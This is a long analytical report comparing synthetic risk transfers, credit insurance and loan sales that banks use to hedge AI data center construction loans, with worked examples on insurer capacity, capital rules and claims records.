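In an SRT, the bank chooses a pool of loans, which stay on its balance sheet, and divides the possible losses into layers called tranches. Investors take one or more layers, usually by buying notes from the bank. Their cash serves as security, and they earn the market rate of interest on it plus a premium from the bank. When a loan in the pool loses money, the bank reduces what it owes on the notes by the amount that falls in the investors' layers. The investors get back what is left at the end.

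Investors put up the cash at the start, so the bank doesn't have to worry about whether they can pay later, as it does with insurers.

Investors usually cover only a thin layer of losses. *The rise and risks of synthetic risk transfers* (Babu, Chui and Stephanou, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements article, reports that EU banks typically keep the first 0.5 to 1.5 percent of losses and transfer the next 5.5 to 7.5 percent. American banks typically transfer the first 12.5 percent, because their capital rules reward a thicker layer.

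A bank can free a lot of capital by transferring a thin layer of losses. In the article's example, a bank has a €1 billion pool of loans with a risk weight of 65 percent. It bears losses on the first 1 percent of the pool and pays investors to cover the next 7 percent. The annual premium is 7 percent of the amount covered, or €4.9 million, and the bank's risk-weighted assets fall from €650 million to €263 million.

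Insurance is a worse source of capital relief than an SRT on the same pool. Covering 60 percent of every loan would remove €270 million of risk-weighted assets if the insurer had a risk weight of 20 percent, but only €90 million if it had a risk weight of 50 percent. The example assumes that the loans earn a margin of 3 percentage points. If insurers took half of that margin on the part they covered, they would charge €9 million a year. So a bank that wanted only capital relief, and had a pool that investors would buy, should normally prefer the SRT.

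The advantage of a risk transfer shrinks for loans with higher risk weights. A bank that used the 130 percent standardized weight for unfinished projects would need to sell investors a much thicker layer to cut its capital requirement by the same proportion, while insurance would save more capital on each dollar it covered.

Market participants told Nadeau that data center SRTs cost 7 to 9 percent a year, compared with 8 to 12 percent for infrastructure SRTs in general (*Investors Warn Data Center SRTs Function as Asset Gathering*). Premium figures for insuring the same loans are not available.

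The table compares the four tools. The times for everything except loan sales are rough estimates.

| | Loan sale | Credit default swap | SRT | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the losses | The buyer, on the part sold | The swap's seller, if the named company defaults | Investors, up to a fixed limit | Insurers, for an agreed percentage of each loan's loss |
| Money in advance | The full price | Collateral that varies with the swap's value | Usually the full amount of cover | None |
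| Loan and client | The bank gives up the loan and perhaps the client | The bank keeps both | The bank keeps both | The bank keeps both |
| Cost | Any discount, plus the lost interest | A yearly premium set by the market | 7 to 9 percent of the amount covered each year, for data centers | Part of the loan's margin |
| Time needed | Weeks to more than six months | Days | Several months | Weeks to months |
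| Best suited to | One loan or a package | One large, well-known company | A pool of many loans | One large loan or several named ones |

A sale also helps with the leverage ratio, which limits a bank's total lending regardless of risk weights. Insurance doesn't lower the exposure used to calculate this ratio, because the loans stay on the balance sheet. Babu and colleagues point out that the same is true of an SRT.

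### One $1 billion pool with two kinds of cover

Suppose a bank has $1 billion of data center loans. It can insure 60 percent of every loan, or it can have investors bear the first $100 million of losses across the pool.

| Loss on the pool | Insurers pay | Bank loses with insurance | Investors pay | Bank loses with the SRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | $18 million | $12 million | $30 million | $0 |
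| $150 million | $90 million | $60 million | $100 million | $50 million |
| $300 million | $180 million | $120 million | $100 million | $200 million |

Insurance covers a share of any loss, while an SRT pays only up to a limit. The SRT pays the bank more until the pool has lost about $167 million, and the insurance pays more after that. If the bank kept the first losses itself, up to 1 percent of the pool, as EU banks usually do, it would bear the first $10 million of every loss in the table.

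The difference is larger for a single big loan. If the pool included one loan of $400 million and the bank recovered nothing from it, investors would pay $100 million, whereas insurers would pay $240 million. Insurance therefore helps much more if a bank is worried that one big project will fail, or has nearly reached its limit on lending to one borrower.

The yearly costs of the SRT and the insurance could be close. The SRT would cost $7 million to $9 million, or 7 to 9 percent of $100 million, if those prices are premiums on top of the market rate of interest. The insurance would cost $7.5 million on the $600 million covered if insurers take half of a 2.5-point margin, as assumed earlier. It would cost $5 million if they take a third of the margin and $10 million if they take two-thirds.

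In a normal year, investors would pay out more than insurers. At the average rates in the Moody's data, the pool would lose about $2.75 million a year. Investors would cover all of that under an SRT, while insurers would cover $1.65 million under an insurance policy. After these payments, an SRT with an $8 million premium would cost the bank $5.25 million, and insurance with a $7.5 million premium would cost it $5.85 million. The bank would be paying about $600,000 a year more for cover that continues into a severe loss. That seems a reasonable price if the bank thinks data centers could do much worse than the projects in Moody's records.

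Selling 60 percent of the pool at 90 cents on the dollar would cost the bank $60 million, equal to eight years of the $7.5 million annual premium. The construction loans would last only about four years. A sale would be far more attractive if the bank could get close to face value.

### Why a few large, similar loans make a difficult SRT

Investors who take the first losses depend on having many loans in the pool. Suppose the $1 billion consists of 1,000 unrelated loans of $1 million each, with the average default rate of 1 percent a year and a loss of 27.5 percent on each default. Over three years, investors could expect about 30 defaults and losses of about $8 million. Actual losses would probably be close to that, so investors can set a premium with some confidence.

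With ten loans of $100 million each, the expected loss is the same, but there is about a 26 percent chance of at least one default. A single default with the average loss would cost the investors $27.5 million, more than a quarter of their money, and four would use up all of it. If insurers covered 60 percent of each loan, one such default would cost them $16.5 million, less than 3 percent of their total cover.

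These odds assume the loans fail independently. If several of the data centers depend on Oracle's rent or OpenAI's demand, their loans could fail together. According to The Decoder, Frank Benhamou of the investment firm Cheyne Capital considers data center deals riskier than typical risk transfers for a similar reason. The sector has only a handful of operators, the loans are heavily concentrated, and construction can fail or go far over budget.

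Data center loans also vary widely in size. S&P Global (2026) found that the average loan in 2025 was $1.2 billion but the median was only $40 million. Banks split the largest loans, but the shares are still big. Eleven lenders took part in a $6.92 billion loan to the data center company QTS in December 2025. An even share would be about $630 million, nearly two-thirds of a $1 billion pool.

A bank can mix data center loans with other loans, but investors told Nadeau that even a 30 percent share can be significant when the first-loss layer is thin. In a $2 billion pool with an 8 percent first-loss layer, investors would have $160 million at risk. If data center loans made up 30 percent of that pool, or $600 million, a 27 percent loss on them would cost investors the full $160 million even if every other loan were repaid.

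Many of the loans are also still exposed to construction problems. Nadeau's sources said projects in development or under construction often make up 50 to 70 percent of data center portfolios. Most of the loans are new, so investors can expect a year of clean payments before any trouble appears.

Data center SRTs pay investors less than other infrastructure deals do, which is odd given all this. Nadeau's sources blame large asset managers that earn fees on the amount they invest and care less about whether the return justifies the risk. The sources said some of these buyers already own stakes in the same data centers. This complaint comes partly from investors who would benefit if the deals paid more, so it deserves some suspicion. But the low returns show that banks could find buyers for some data center SRTs, at least while a few very large investors wanted them.

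That makes it harder to argue that HSBC and Barclays went to insurers because investors wouldn't take the risk. In principle, Barclays could have hedged all $10 billion of its AI debt with a 10 percent first-loss layer, which would have required investors to deposit $1 billion. Investors worldwide bought €21 billion of SRT tranches in 2024, according to Babu and colleagues, so raising that amount was possible. But it would have been a very large bet on one industry in a market with few buyers. In the UK, the ten largest sellers of protection accounted for nearly 60 percent of recent SRT volume.

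### What other banks tried

Morgan Stanley was among the first banks to consider an SRT for AI loans. Duarte and colleagues reported in December 2025 that it had held preliminary talks with investors about a pool of loans to businesses involved in AI infrastructure. They did not give the pool's size. The bank was also exploring other ways to hedge or share the risk. In May 2026, MT Newswires still listed Morgan Stanley among the banks looking at loan sales and SRTs. By August it was leading the planned bond refinancing of Anthropic's Texas campus, according to Colliander. Nobody has reported that Morgan Stanley completed the SRT.

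JPMorgan, named in the same May report, was still seeking investors at the end of November, this time alongside Citigroup. EconoTimes gives no size or price for either bank's plan and reports no completed deal. JPMorgan's search of more than six months suggests that these deals are slow to arrange, although the bank may have changed the loans or the structure during that time.

Some banks have completed risk transfers to investors. TD Bank, a Canadian lender, transferred the first 8 percent of losses on a $2 billion pool to the investment firm Blackstone, according to Nadeau's sources. The deal repeated an earlier one, and the pool included assets other than data centers.

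BBVA, a Spanish bank, completed a significant risk transfer on €2 billion of project finance loans and said the deal would release close to 80 percent of the capital the loans initially required. Insurance on 60 percent of the same loans could not have released more than 60 percent of that capital. About 30 percent of the pool was in technology, media and telecommunications, including data centers, fiber networks and towers, and another 30 percent was in renewable energy. In late November, EconoTimes reported that BBVA was discussing a risk transfer on a project finance portfolio of about the same size, of which roughly a quarter, or $547 million, was data center loans. That may be the same deal at an earlier stage or a new one.

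Deutsche Bank was making a similar move on data centers, according to Duarte and Baigorri, but its SRT whose terms are known covered ordinary corporate loans. Bloomberg Law's *Deutsche Bank Nears SRT Deal Agreed Before Middle East War* (2026) reports that the bank was close to completing that deal in March 2026, with more than $500 million of notes. Investors had agreed to a $6.4 billion loan pool, up from the $4 billion the bank first planned. No data center SRT is known to have grown like that, which fits the view that a broad pool of company loans is easier to sell.

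The banks' nationality probably matters too. An American bank that wants capital relief as well as protection has a strong reason to choose an SRT, while a UK bank can get relief from either an SRT or insurance. Octus' *SRT Weekly Wrap* finds that much of the growth in data center SRTs comes from American and Canadian institutions, and that lenders are turning to SRTs as they reach their internal limits on digital infrastructure. HSBC and Barclays may have had the same problem as JPMorgan, with insurance as an additional way to solve it.

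### Using several tools together

A bank can sell part of a loan, insure part of what remains and hedge its exposure to the tenant with a swap. Suppose it is left holding $900 million of a loan and sells $300 million. If it insures 60 percent of the other $600 million, it bears the borrower's credit risk on $240 million. It has paid the sale discount on only a third of its original holding and still has a large enough share to matter to the client.

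One deal can also combine these tools. In BBVA's deal, investors put up cash for the first losses, while another party promised to cover the next layer without depositing anything. Insurers often take that second role because an unfunded promise suits their business better than buying notes. AXA XL, AXIS Capital and Liberty Specialty Markets were among the companies that gave unfunded guarantees in a separate $500 million deal on trade finance loans, according to *Deutsche Bank, Santander Test World Bank's Risk Transfer Engine* (Duarte, 2026).

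Brokers are trying to bring the same idea to data centers. Alex Wolfson of Marsh said the firm was working on policies that cover a whole portfolio and on excess-of-loss policies, which pay only after losses pass an agreed amount, according to Insurance Business' *AI data centres put insurers’ capacity and credit risk under stress test*. If a bank combined an excess-of-loss policy with an SRT on the $1 billion pool, investors could bear the first $100 million of losses and insurers the next $200 million. The bank would have to pay two premiums, but it would lose nothing on a $300 million loss, compared with $120 million under ordinary insurance or $200 million under the SRT alone.

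An insurance contract may forbid the bank to hedge the uninsured share of a loan. EU rules also require a bank to keep an economic interest in loans it uses for an SRT. A bank would therefore have to decide early which loans to offer to insurers and which to put in a pool for investors. The biggest loans would go to insurers, because loans that large would unbalance the pool.

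## What would insurers take on, and how much more can they hold?

Each insurer would take on the risk of a rare but large claim in return for a small yearly premium. The credit insurance market as a whole could probably absorb the $2.5 billion to $5 billion of cover that Barclays may have wanted. But several insurers that cover this kind of loan were already near their limits on data centers in May 2026, so Barclays might have to accept less cover or pay more for it. Nobody has reported that the October talks have added to insurers' exposure.

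### One insurer's share of the loan

An insurer doesn't acquire the loan it covers. It collects a premium and owes nothing unless the project company defaults.

If 60 percent of the same $400 million loan is insured and ten insurers split the cover equally, each takes on $24 million. At a premium of 1 percent a year, each receives $240,000 annually. The 1 percent rate is two-fifths of a 2.5-point margin, slightly less than the half assumed earlier.

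If the borrower defaults and the lenders recover 65 percent of the loan, the loss is $140 million. The bank bears $56 million and the insurers $84 million. Each insurer loses $8.4 million, equal to 35 years of premium.

An insurer may need much more cash than that at first. If the policy pays in one sum, each insurer pays the full $24 million and gets $15.6 million back when the lenders sell the site, perhaps years later.

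Insurers can accept these odds only if they cover many loans. An insurer with a $24 million share of each of 50 loans could owe up to $1.2 billion and would collect $12 million a year in premiums. If 1 percent of the loans default in an average year, it would see one default every two years on average, and claims would average $4.2 million a year, or 35 percent of premiums. With the 27.5 percent average loss in the Moody's data, claims would average 27.5 percent of premiums.

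That is close to insurers' recent experience. Howden Re (2026), a reinsurance broker, puts claims at 26 percent of premiums for American credit, surety and fidelity insurance in the first half of 2025. It considers those lines a reasonable proxy for the global credit and political risk market. A price of 1 percent therefore looks plausible for an ordinary project.

The premium could be too low for an AI data center. If 2 percent of these loans defaulted each year, with a 35 percent loss on each, claims would take 70 percent of the premium, and brokers' commissions and the insurer's own costs could use up the rest. If five of the 50 loans failed in one year, the insurer would pay $42 million in claims, or three and a half years of premium from all 50 policies.

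### What the insurer's accounts show

Most large insurers in the UK and the EU use an accounting standard called IFRS 17. Under this standard, the insurer estimates all the money it will receive and pay over the life of the policy. It doesn't list the loan as an asset or the $24 million it has promised as a debt.

Each insurer in the example expects $960,000 of premium from a four-year policy and, at the Moody's averages, $264,000 of claims. If commissions and other costs come to $290,000, about $400,000 is left. Part of this is an allowance for uncertainty and the rest is expected profit. The insurer has to spread that profit over the four years rather than report it when it signs the policy, so its balance sheet hardly changes on the first day.

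If the project gets into trouble, the insurer raises its estimate of claims. The increase first reduces the profit the insurer has yet to report on a group of similar policies, and the insurer reports any excess as an immediate loss. After a default, the insurer would record a liability of roughly $8.4 million for this policy.

Insurers also have to describe where their risks are concentrated, but they can do this by product or region rather than by industry, so outsiders usually can't tell from an insurer's accounts how many data center loans it covers. As long as the borrowers keep paying, those policies are a small part of a much larger total.

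### How insurers share the risk

The bank's broker finds a lead insurer, which negotiates the price and wording. Other insurers then each take a percentage of the same cover. Each insurer normally owes only its own share, so the others don't have to make up the difference if one fails to pay.

Most of these insurers pass some of the risk on to reinsurers. In a quota share, the reinsurer receives a fixed percentage of every premium and pays the same percentage of every claim. It also pays the insurer a commission for finding and managing the business. With a 50 percent quota share, an insurer in the example would pass on $120,000 of its yearly premium and $4.2 million of its $8.4 million loss.

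With excess-of-loss reinsurance, an insurer that keeps the first $5 million of any loss would pass on $3.4 million of an $8.4 million loss. These contracts often count losses separately for each borrower, which is a problem for insurers of data center loans because each project borrows through its own company. An insurer that lost $8.4 million on each of ten projects would keep $50 million of the $84 million total, even if one tenant had caused all ten defaults.

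Reinsurance for credit risk was plentiful in 2026. Marsh Re's *Global Specialties 2026 Market Update* (2026) reports that risk-adjusted prices for excess-of-loss cover fell by 10 to 15 percent in January and that commissions on quota shares rose. Marsh Re, the reinsurance arm of the broker Marsh, describes reinsurers' interest in the business as unprecedented and attributes this partly to spare capital and a wish to diversify away from natural catastrophes.

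That interest could fade for reasons unrelated to credit. If a bad hurricane season raised the price of catastrophe cover, some reinsurers would move their capital into that market. Reinsurance contracts for credit usually last a year but protect the policies written in that year until those policies expire. A retreat by reinsurers would therefore mostly restrict new cover and might not affect banks whose policies were already in force.

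Reinsurance can also concentrate a risk that the insurers thought they had spread. Suppose all ten insurers in the example have 50 percent quota shares, and the same reinsurer takes a fifth of each quota share. It bears the risk on $24 million of the loan, as much as each insurer originally took, without having chosen the loan. If it also sold direct cover on the loan, its exposure would double.

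Todd Lynady, who heads the North American credit team at the broker Willis (WTW), said in Global Trade Review's *Risk, reframed* (2026) that underwriters may put a few hundred million dollars into each of several projects to avoid obvious concentration, but that the market pays too little attention to the "stacking and clashing of risk".

### The capital behind the promise

EU insurers follow rules called Solvency II, and the UK has kept a modified version. Both require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. Large groups often calculate that amount with their own models, which their supervisor has to approve. Other insurers use a standard formula.

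The formula includes two shocks for credit insurance. In one, the insurer's two largest exposures default and each costs it 10 percent of the amount insured. In the other, a recession costs it a full year of premiums. The formula squares the two losses, adds the squares and takes the square root of the sum, on the assumption that both losses are unlikely to be at their worst together.

For the insurer with 50 shares of $24 million, the two defaults cost $4.8 million and the recession costs $12 million:

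√(4.8² + 12²) = $12.9 million.

The full requirement is higher because the insurer also needs capital in case its premiums or reserves are too low, though it gets some credit for diversification across its other business. Even if these other charges tripled the amount, the insurer would need about $39 million for $1.2 billion of cover. A bank with a 14 percent capital ratio would need about $94 million for the same amount of loans at a 56 percent risk weight from its own model, or $218 million at the standardized weight of 130 percent.

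This difference helps explain why an insurer can sell cover at a price a bank will pay. The difference is partly justified, because an insurer that also covers ships, factories and hospitals doesn't expect large claims from all of them in the same year.

The assumed 10 percent loss is harder to justify for data center loans than for trade credit, where the insured amount is a limit that the buyer of the goods may not fully use. A construction loan is fully drawn by the time it falls due. At a 35 percent loss, the two defaults would cost the insurer $16.8 million before reinsurance, three and a half times the loss under the formula. A careful insurer would allow for the higher loss in its own model or hold extra capital.

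### Who sells the cover

The insurers that Barclays and HSBC approached have not been named, but a recent deal gives a good idea of who is in the market. On 30 November the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's arm for lending to private companies, announced $7 billion of credit insurance from 22 insurers. They included Allianz Trade, Munich Re, The Hartford, Convex, Renaissance Re and Westfield, according to *World Bank's Private Sector Arm Sets Up $7 Billion Credit Facility* (Shalal, 2026). Gallagher lists recent underwriter hires at AXIS, Liberty, Canopius, Brit, Chaucer and Fidelis, among others. Several of these companies operate through Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where groups of investors back individual underwriting teams.

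Willis counted 75 insurers of credit and political risk in its *Credit and Political Risk Insurance Capacity Survey and Market Update 2025* (Ashworth, 2025), up from 67 a year earlier. Willis also sent insurers 19 percent more deals in 2024 than in 2023.

Brokers measure capacity by adding up the most that each insurer could cover on one deal. Gallagher counted more than $4 billion for a single government borrower in March 2026, and described the total for private borrowers as "not far behind". Willis had already counted $4 billion for government borrowers in an earlier survey, according to Insurance Day's *CPRI capacity grows to record levels*, so the brokers evidently count somewhat differently. The total for a data center loan could be lower, because many insurers have separate limits for non-trade credit.

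Even $4 billion of cover would fall short on the largest loans, because each insurer limits its total exposure to a borrower, whichever bank buys the policy. If all 20 banks in the $18 billion New Mexico loan held equal shares and wanted to insure 60 percent of them, they would need $10.8 billion of cover. The $4 billion would be enough for about seven banks at most.

In practice, insurers commit much less than their maximums. Ashworth gives the example of an insurer that never takes more than $30 million or $50 million of a deal, so it doesn't need a theoretical limit of $150 million. At that size, a bank insuring 60 percent of a $900 million loan would need between 11 and 18 insurers, rather than the six assumed earlier. Some insurers had recently cut their maximums while increasing the amounts they typically cover, so lower maximums don't necessarily mean that banks can buy less insurance.

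### How full insurers are on data centers

The best evidence on data centers is a later Willis survey, published in May 2026. Claims Journal reports that credit insurers had increased their exposure to data center finance, and that several providers of non-trade cover told Willis they were "approaching sector limits or are already full". Alex Wolfson of Marsh, a rival broker, said something similar, according to Insurance Business. By the end of October, Duarte and Baigorri were reporting that some insurers had nearly run out of capacity.

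Coface and Allianz disagreed, telling Global Trade Review in September that they had no concerns about capacity at present. But Coface and Allianz's credit insurance arm are best known for covering goods sold on credit, and data centers create plenty of that business by buying chips, cables and cooling equipment. An insurer with ample room for 90-day invoices may have none for a four-year construction loan. Insurers also have little reason to tell customers that they are running out of capacity.

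The shortage seems to be specific to data centers. Howden Re reports that credit insurers offered larger amounts per risk in 2025 and several new companies entered the market, although demand still exceeded capacity in some areas. Prices for standardized risks had fallen by 10 to 20 points from their post-pandemic highs. An insurer with plenty of capital can therefore still turn down Barclays because of its limit on data centers.

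These limits work much like a bank's own. Suppose an insurer will insure no more than $300 million of data center loans and has already committed $250 million. It can take two more shares of $24 million and then has to wait until an old policy expires. That wait may be six years instead of four if the borrowers on its existing policies use their extension options and the policies cover the extensions.

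A higher premium would give an insurer a reason to raise its limit, but its managers also have reason to be cautious. Simpson's *Global CPRI claims review 2025* (2026) reports that Willis expected credit and political risk claims to rise over the next 12 to 24 months as credit conditions tightened. Experienced underwriters are also scarce. Howden Re warns that senior managers often regard credit insurance as a niche business, which can weaken their long-term commitment if losses are worse than expected. One bad data center claim might therefore reduce the market's capacity by more than the amount of the claim.

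### Whether $10 billion would fit

Barclays may have wanted $2.5 billion to $5 billion of cover, which would add only 1 to 3 percent to the insured exposure of the 46 banks in the industry survey. Those banks had $191 billion of insured exposure at the end of 2024, up from $130 billion in 2019, according to IACPM (2026).

A $5 billion purchase would be much larger relative to the insured exposure of similar banks. European banks outside the EU, a group that includes those in the UK and Switzerland, had only $20 billion of insured exposure in the same survey. The purchase would increase that total by a quarter, all of it in one industry.

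The total hardly grew in the first half of 2025, reaching $191.5 billion. Global Trade Review's *Banks’ use of credit insurance falters, pausing growth run* reports that industry experts saw this as a possible early effect of new bank capital rules in the EU and Asia. If so, banks were buying less because the insurance reduced their capital requirements by less, and insurers still had room for more. These figures predate much of the AI lending that filled insurers' data center limits.

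The IFC deal shows that insurers can take on several billion dollars at once. An even split of the $7 billion would give each of the 22 insurers about $318 million. The IFC had signed a similar $6 billion facility in February, bringing the total to $13 billion in ten months. But the IFC loans Shalal describes are to companies in energy, farming, health, tourism and several other industries across many developing countries, so a collapse in demand for AI computing would hurt few of the borrowers.

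The table shows how much cover each insurer would have to take as an equal share, depending on how many were willing to sell it to Barclays.

| Number of insurers | Each insurer's share of $2.5 billion | Each insurer's share of $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $250 million | $500 million |
| 22 | $114 million | $227 million |
| 40 | $63 million | $125 million |
| 75 | $33 million | $67 million |

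If Barclays' debt consisted of 11 loans of about $900 million, each of 22 insurers would have roughly $10 million to $21 million at risk on each loan, within the $30 million to $50 million that an insurer might commit to one deal. The main obstacle is the industry limit, because each insurer would need room for $114 million to $227 million of new data center cover across all 11 loans. If a typical insurer had only $50 million left, as in the earlier example, Barclays would need 50 insurers for the smaller amount of cover and 100 for the larger, compared with the 75 that Willis counted in 2025.

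On these rough numbers, $2.5 billion looks possible with a large group of insurers, but $5 billion looks difficult unless some of them raise their limits. Barclays would also compete with any other bank seeking similar insurance. It might do better by insuring a few loans at a time, starting with tenants that insurers don't already cover heavily. HSBC's mix of projects should be easier to insure.

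### The $15 billion for physical damage

The much higher capacity figures for data centers are for a different kind of insurance. In July 2026 Willis estimated that the global market could provide up to $15 billion of insurance for a large data center, according to the trade site Reinsurance News. That insurance would cover risks to the site and its operation, not a loan default.

Property insurance is also a far bigger business. S&P Global Ratings' *Data Centers Offer A Hyperscale Pool Of Insurable Risks* estimates that data centers could generate $10 billion of new premiums in 2026, nearly all of it for risks other than loan default. Covering $5 billion of loans for Barclays at a premium of 1 percent a year would bring in $50 million annually. An insurance group that sells both property and loan default cover could easily decide that its data center capacity is worth more in property.

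Property insurers are also struggling with the size of the projects. *Zurich warns data centre boom is straining insurance market* (Recamara, 2026) reports that the average value of the projects Zurich insures has risen from $150 million to $3 billion in five years. Zurich complained that pressure from lenders had removed loss limits from policies, leaving insurers exposed to much larger claims. *Data center scale is maxing out US insurance limits* (San Jose, 2026) adds that developers are moving into storm-prone states, which makes the shortage worse. Some large insurers now offer limits in the low billions for one site, but S&P Global Ratings expects the biggest locations to contain $20 billion to $30 billion of insurable property.

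A shortage of property insurance can lead to a credit loss. Suppose a storm destroys a campus that secures an $18 billion loan, and the owner has $15 billion of property cover. Even if the lenders have first claim on the payout, they are $3 billion short. Unless the owner or tenant makes up the difference, the banks and their credit insurers share that loss. Such a total loss is very unlikely because most storms and fires damage only part of a site, but a credit insurer should still ask how much property cover a project has.

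### The same groups on both sides

Insurance Insider's *Data centre dispatches* names Zurich, Starr, Chubb, Allianz and Liberty as major insurers of data center construction, and Swiss Re and Munich Re as major reinsurers. Allianz and Munich Re also appear in the IFC's credit facility, and Liberty sells credit cover to banks. At least three groups are therefore large in both construction and credit insurance, although this doesn't show that any of them has insured both a building and the loan that paid for it.

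If a group has written both property and credit policies on a data center hit by a storm, it doesn't pay for the same loss twice, because the property payout helps repay the lenders and so reduces the credit claim. A fall in demand for AI could produce credit claims on many loans without damaging any buildings, and could also reduce the value of data center bonds that the group had bought with its premiums.

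Insurers, including Munich Re, also promise to cover losses in significant risk transfers. At the end of 2025 they had €10.9 billion of these promises outstanding, linked to €366 billion of loans, according to Duarte (2026), in *Insurers Want a Bigger Slice of the Bank Risk Transfer Boom*. They provided €4.7 billion of that in 2025, up from €2.7 billion in 2024. In a survey, 14 insurers said they expected to take part in about 50 percent more deals in 2026.

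Loans to companies made up 58 percent of the new business and home loans another 20 percent, so data centers were probably a small part of it. But this cover can be riskier per dollar than ordinary credit insurance. Insurers that shared deals in 2025 each took €50 million on average, Octus reports, and the typical layer covered losses between 2 and 7.9 percent of the loan pool. An insurer would lose its entire €50 million if losses on the pool reached 7.9 percent, whereas on a single insured loan it would lose everything only if the lenders recovered nothing.

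### Data center debt as an investment

Insurers invest their premiums until they need the money for claims, and many have bought data center debt. *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure* (Lucas, 2026) describes American insurers "pouring capital" into projects that had investment-grade ratings before construction was finished. Life insurers particularly want long-term bonds because they may not have to pay policyholders for decades.

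The wider figures give only a loose upper limit, because insurers often buy this debt privately and private credit includes many other industries. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, estimated the global private credit market at about $2 trillion at the end of 2024, and insurers are only one group of investors in it. In a Marsh survey reported by Reinsurance News in July 2026, 57 percent of insurers planned to put more money into private credit over the next one to two years, up from 32 percent in a similar 2024 survey. S&P Global Ratings' *Insurance Brief* describes European insurers' illiquid holdings as large in absolute terms but limited as a share of their assets.

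An insurance group can build up a large exposure to one company without any department noticing. Suppose its credit insurance team covers $24 million of each of five loans that depend on Oracle's rent, and its life insurance company holds $200 million of bonds for other Oracle sites. If Oracle's finances collapsed, the group might lose 35 percent of the $120 million it had insured, or $42 million, while its bonds fell by 15 percent, or $30 million. The group would lose $72 million because of one tenant, even though each team might have been well within its own limit.

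The life insurer that owns the bonds is usually a different legal entity from the company that signed the bank's policy, so losses on the bonds don't directly reduce the money available for the bank's claim. But the parent company might have less to spare if both subsidiaries needed help. Rating agencies also often look at the whole group, so losses at the life insurer could lower the credit insurer's rating, which could increase the capital the bank needs. S&P Global Ratings did not expect the industry's data center business to affect insurers' ratings in the near term, but its assessment mainly covered property and related insurance.

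### What supervisors are examining

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates insurance regulation among US states, has been reviewing insurers' data center investments. According to Lucas, who cites the Financial Times, the review covers the tenants' credit quality, the terms on which they can leave their leases, and the construction companies' record of delays and cost overruns. A credit insurer would check the same things before covering a construction loan.

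The review could force insurers to hold more capital. Most ratings on this debt are private, but insurers have to file them with the NAIC because the ratings determine how much capital each investment requires. Since January 2026 the NAIC has been able to override a rating that differs from its own analysis by more than three notches, the steps on a rating scale. If the NAIC treated a bond rated BBB as BB-, four notches lower, a life insurer's basic capital charge on $100 million of the bonds would rise from about $1.5 million to about $6 million. Insurers that expected such overrides might buy less of the long-term debt that construction lenders need for refinancing.

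The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), which sets global standards, warns in its mid-year *Global Insurance Market Report (GIMAR)* (2026) that rising interest rates and wider credit spreads could particularly hurt insurers with a lot of infrastructure finance, structured credit or lower-rated debt. It also points to insurers' growing links with banks through exposure to the same assets. The report doesn't mention data centers, but a policy on a bank's data center loan would create such a link.

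The IAIS found the industry in good health overall. Across 56 of the largest insurance groups, capital fell slightly in 2025 but stayed well above requirements. The IAIS's measure of the risk these groups pose to the financial system rose slightly, partly because they had become more connected to other financial companies. A fuller report is due in December 2026.

Neither the NAIC nor the IAIS has focused on policies like the ones Barclays wanted. The NAIC's review concerns investments, and the IAIS report mentions credit insurance only briefly, as one of several lines of business that geopolitical conflict could hurt. To measure how much data center risk an insurance group had taken on, a supervisor would need to add the group's credit policies, reinsurance and risk transfers to its bonds, and sort them all by tenant.

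## Would the cover hold if many data center loans failed together?

Most of the cover would probably hold. Insurers have paid nearly all the claims that banks are known to have made on this kind of policy since 2007. A large bank that used many insurers would also lose more from the uninsured part of its loans than from insurers failing. But past claims were mostly small and came from many countries and industries, so they are weak evidence of how insurers would cope if one industry collapsed.

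### What the bank would still lose

The bank always bears the losses on the share it doesn't insure. If it insures 60 percent of the $400 million loan and the lenders lose 60 cents on the dollar instead of 35, the bank's own loss rises from $56 million to $96 million, even if every insurer pays.

Delayed claim payments also cost banks money. ITFA (2025) analyzed claims from nine banks and put the average cost of delay at about 6 percent of the insured amount, or $14 million on cover of $240 million. ITFA calculated this cost as interest at 5 percentage points above a European benchmark rate. The benchmark was close to zero for much of the period, so 6 percent is roughly the interest on a delay of a little over a year.

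An insurer can also reduce or refuse a claim if the bank breaks the policy's terms. Clifford Chance (2025) notes in a briefing on trade credit insurance that insurers can commonly cancel the cover or cut a claim if the bank hasn't paid the premium. An insurer that pays a claim usually takes over the bank's right to pursue the borrower. The bank must not unreasonably weaken that right before then, and even a careless message to the borrower could do so.

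Clifford Chance also warns about renegotiated debts. The insurers might pay at once or cover the revised debt, and the bank could face a shortfall. This matters a lot for a half-built data center, because lenders may recover more by giving the project time than by selling it. In a group of 20 banks, a majority might agree to extend the loan while one bank's insurers object. A careful bank would settle in advance what happens to its cover if the other lenders outvote it.

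Finally, the insurer may fail. ITFA looked at 34 insurers that defaulted on loans from European banks between 2000 and 2020. The banks lost 15 percent on average, or 7 percent when weighted by loan size. Policyholders normally get paid before lenders, so a bank with an unpaid claim might lose less. None of the 34 had an investment-grade rating a year before it defaulted, which suggests that a bank would usually have some warning. The bank might still be unable to replace the cover, because few insurers would take on a loan that was already in trouble.

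The European Banking Authority pointed out that only four of those 34 insurers were from the EU. That is too few to show how much a bank would recover from a failed insurer under current European rules.

### The claims record

The figures that go back furthest cover 2007 to 2019. Banks and other regulated lenders made 520 claims worth $3.42 billion, and insurers paid all but 15 in full, according to the Lloyd's Market Association's *International structured credit insurers deliver ‘outstanding’ claims payment performance in 2018-19* (2020). Each of the 15 disputes arose because the lender had not met an obligation within its control. Insurers still paid 44 percent of the disputed amounts, which left about $68 million unpaid, or 2 percent of the value of all 520 claims.

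The newest figures are in the Lloyd's Market Association's *Claims under policies covering comprehensive non-payment for regulated financial institutions* (2026). Insurers owed $438 million on 136 claims in 2025. By the end of the year, they had not paid $89 million of that, on four claims, because they were waiting for the authorities to clarify how sanctions applied. They paid another three claims, worth $14 million, late because of payment processing problems. The previous edition (Lloyd's Market Association, 2025) reported that insurers had honored all 185 claims in 2024, four of them late.

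| Who supplied the data | Period | Claims | Amount | Problems with payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brokers | 2007–2019 | 520 | $3.42 billion | Insurers paid 15 claims only in part |
| Brokers and insurers | 2021–2025 | 878 | $2.92 billion | In 2025, sanctions checks held up $89 million |
| Nine banks | 2009–2023 | 1,087 | Not given | No refusals; delay cost about 6 percent |

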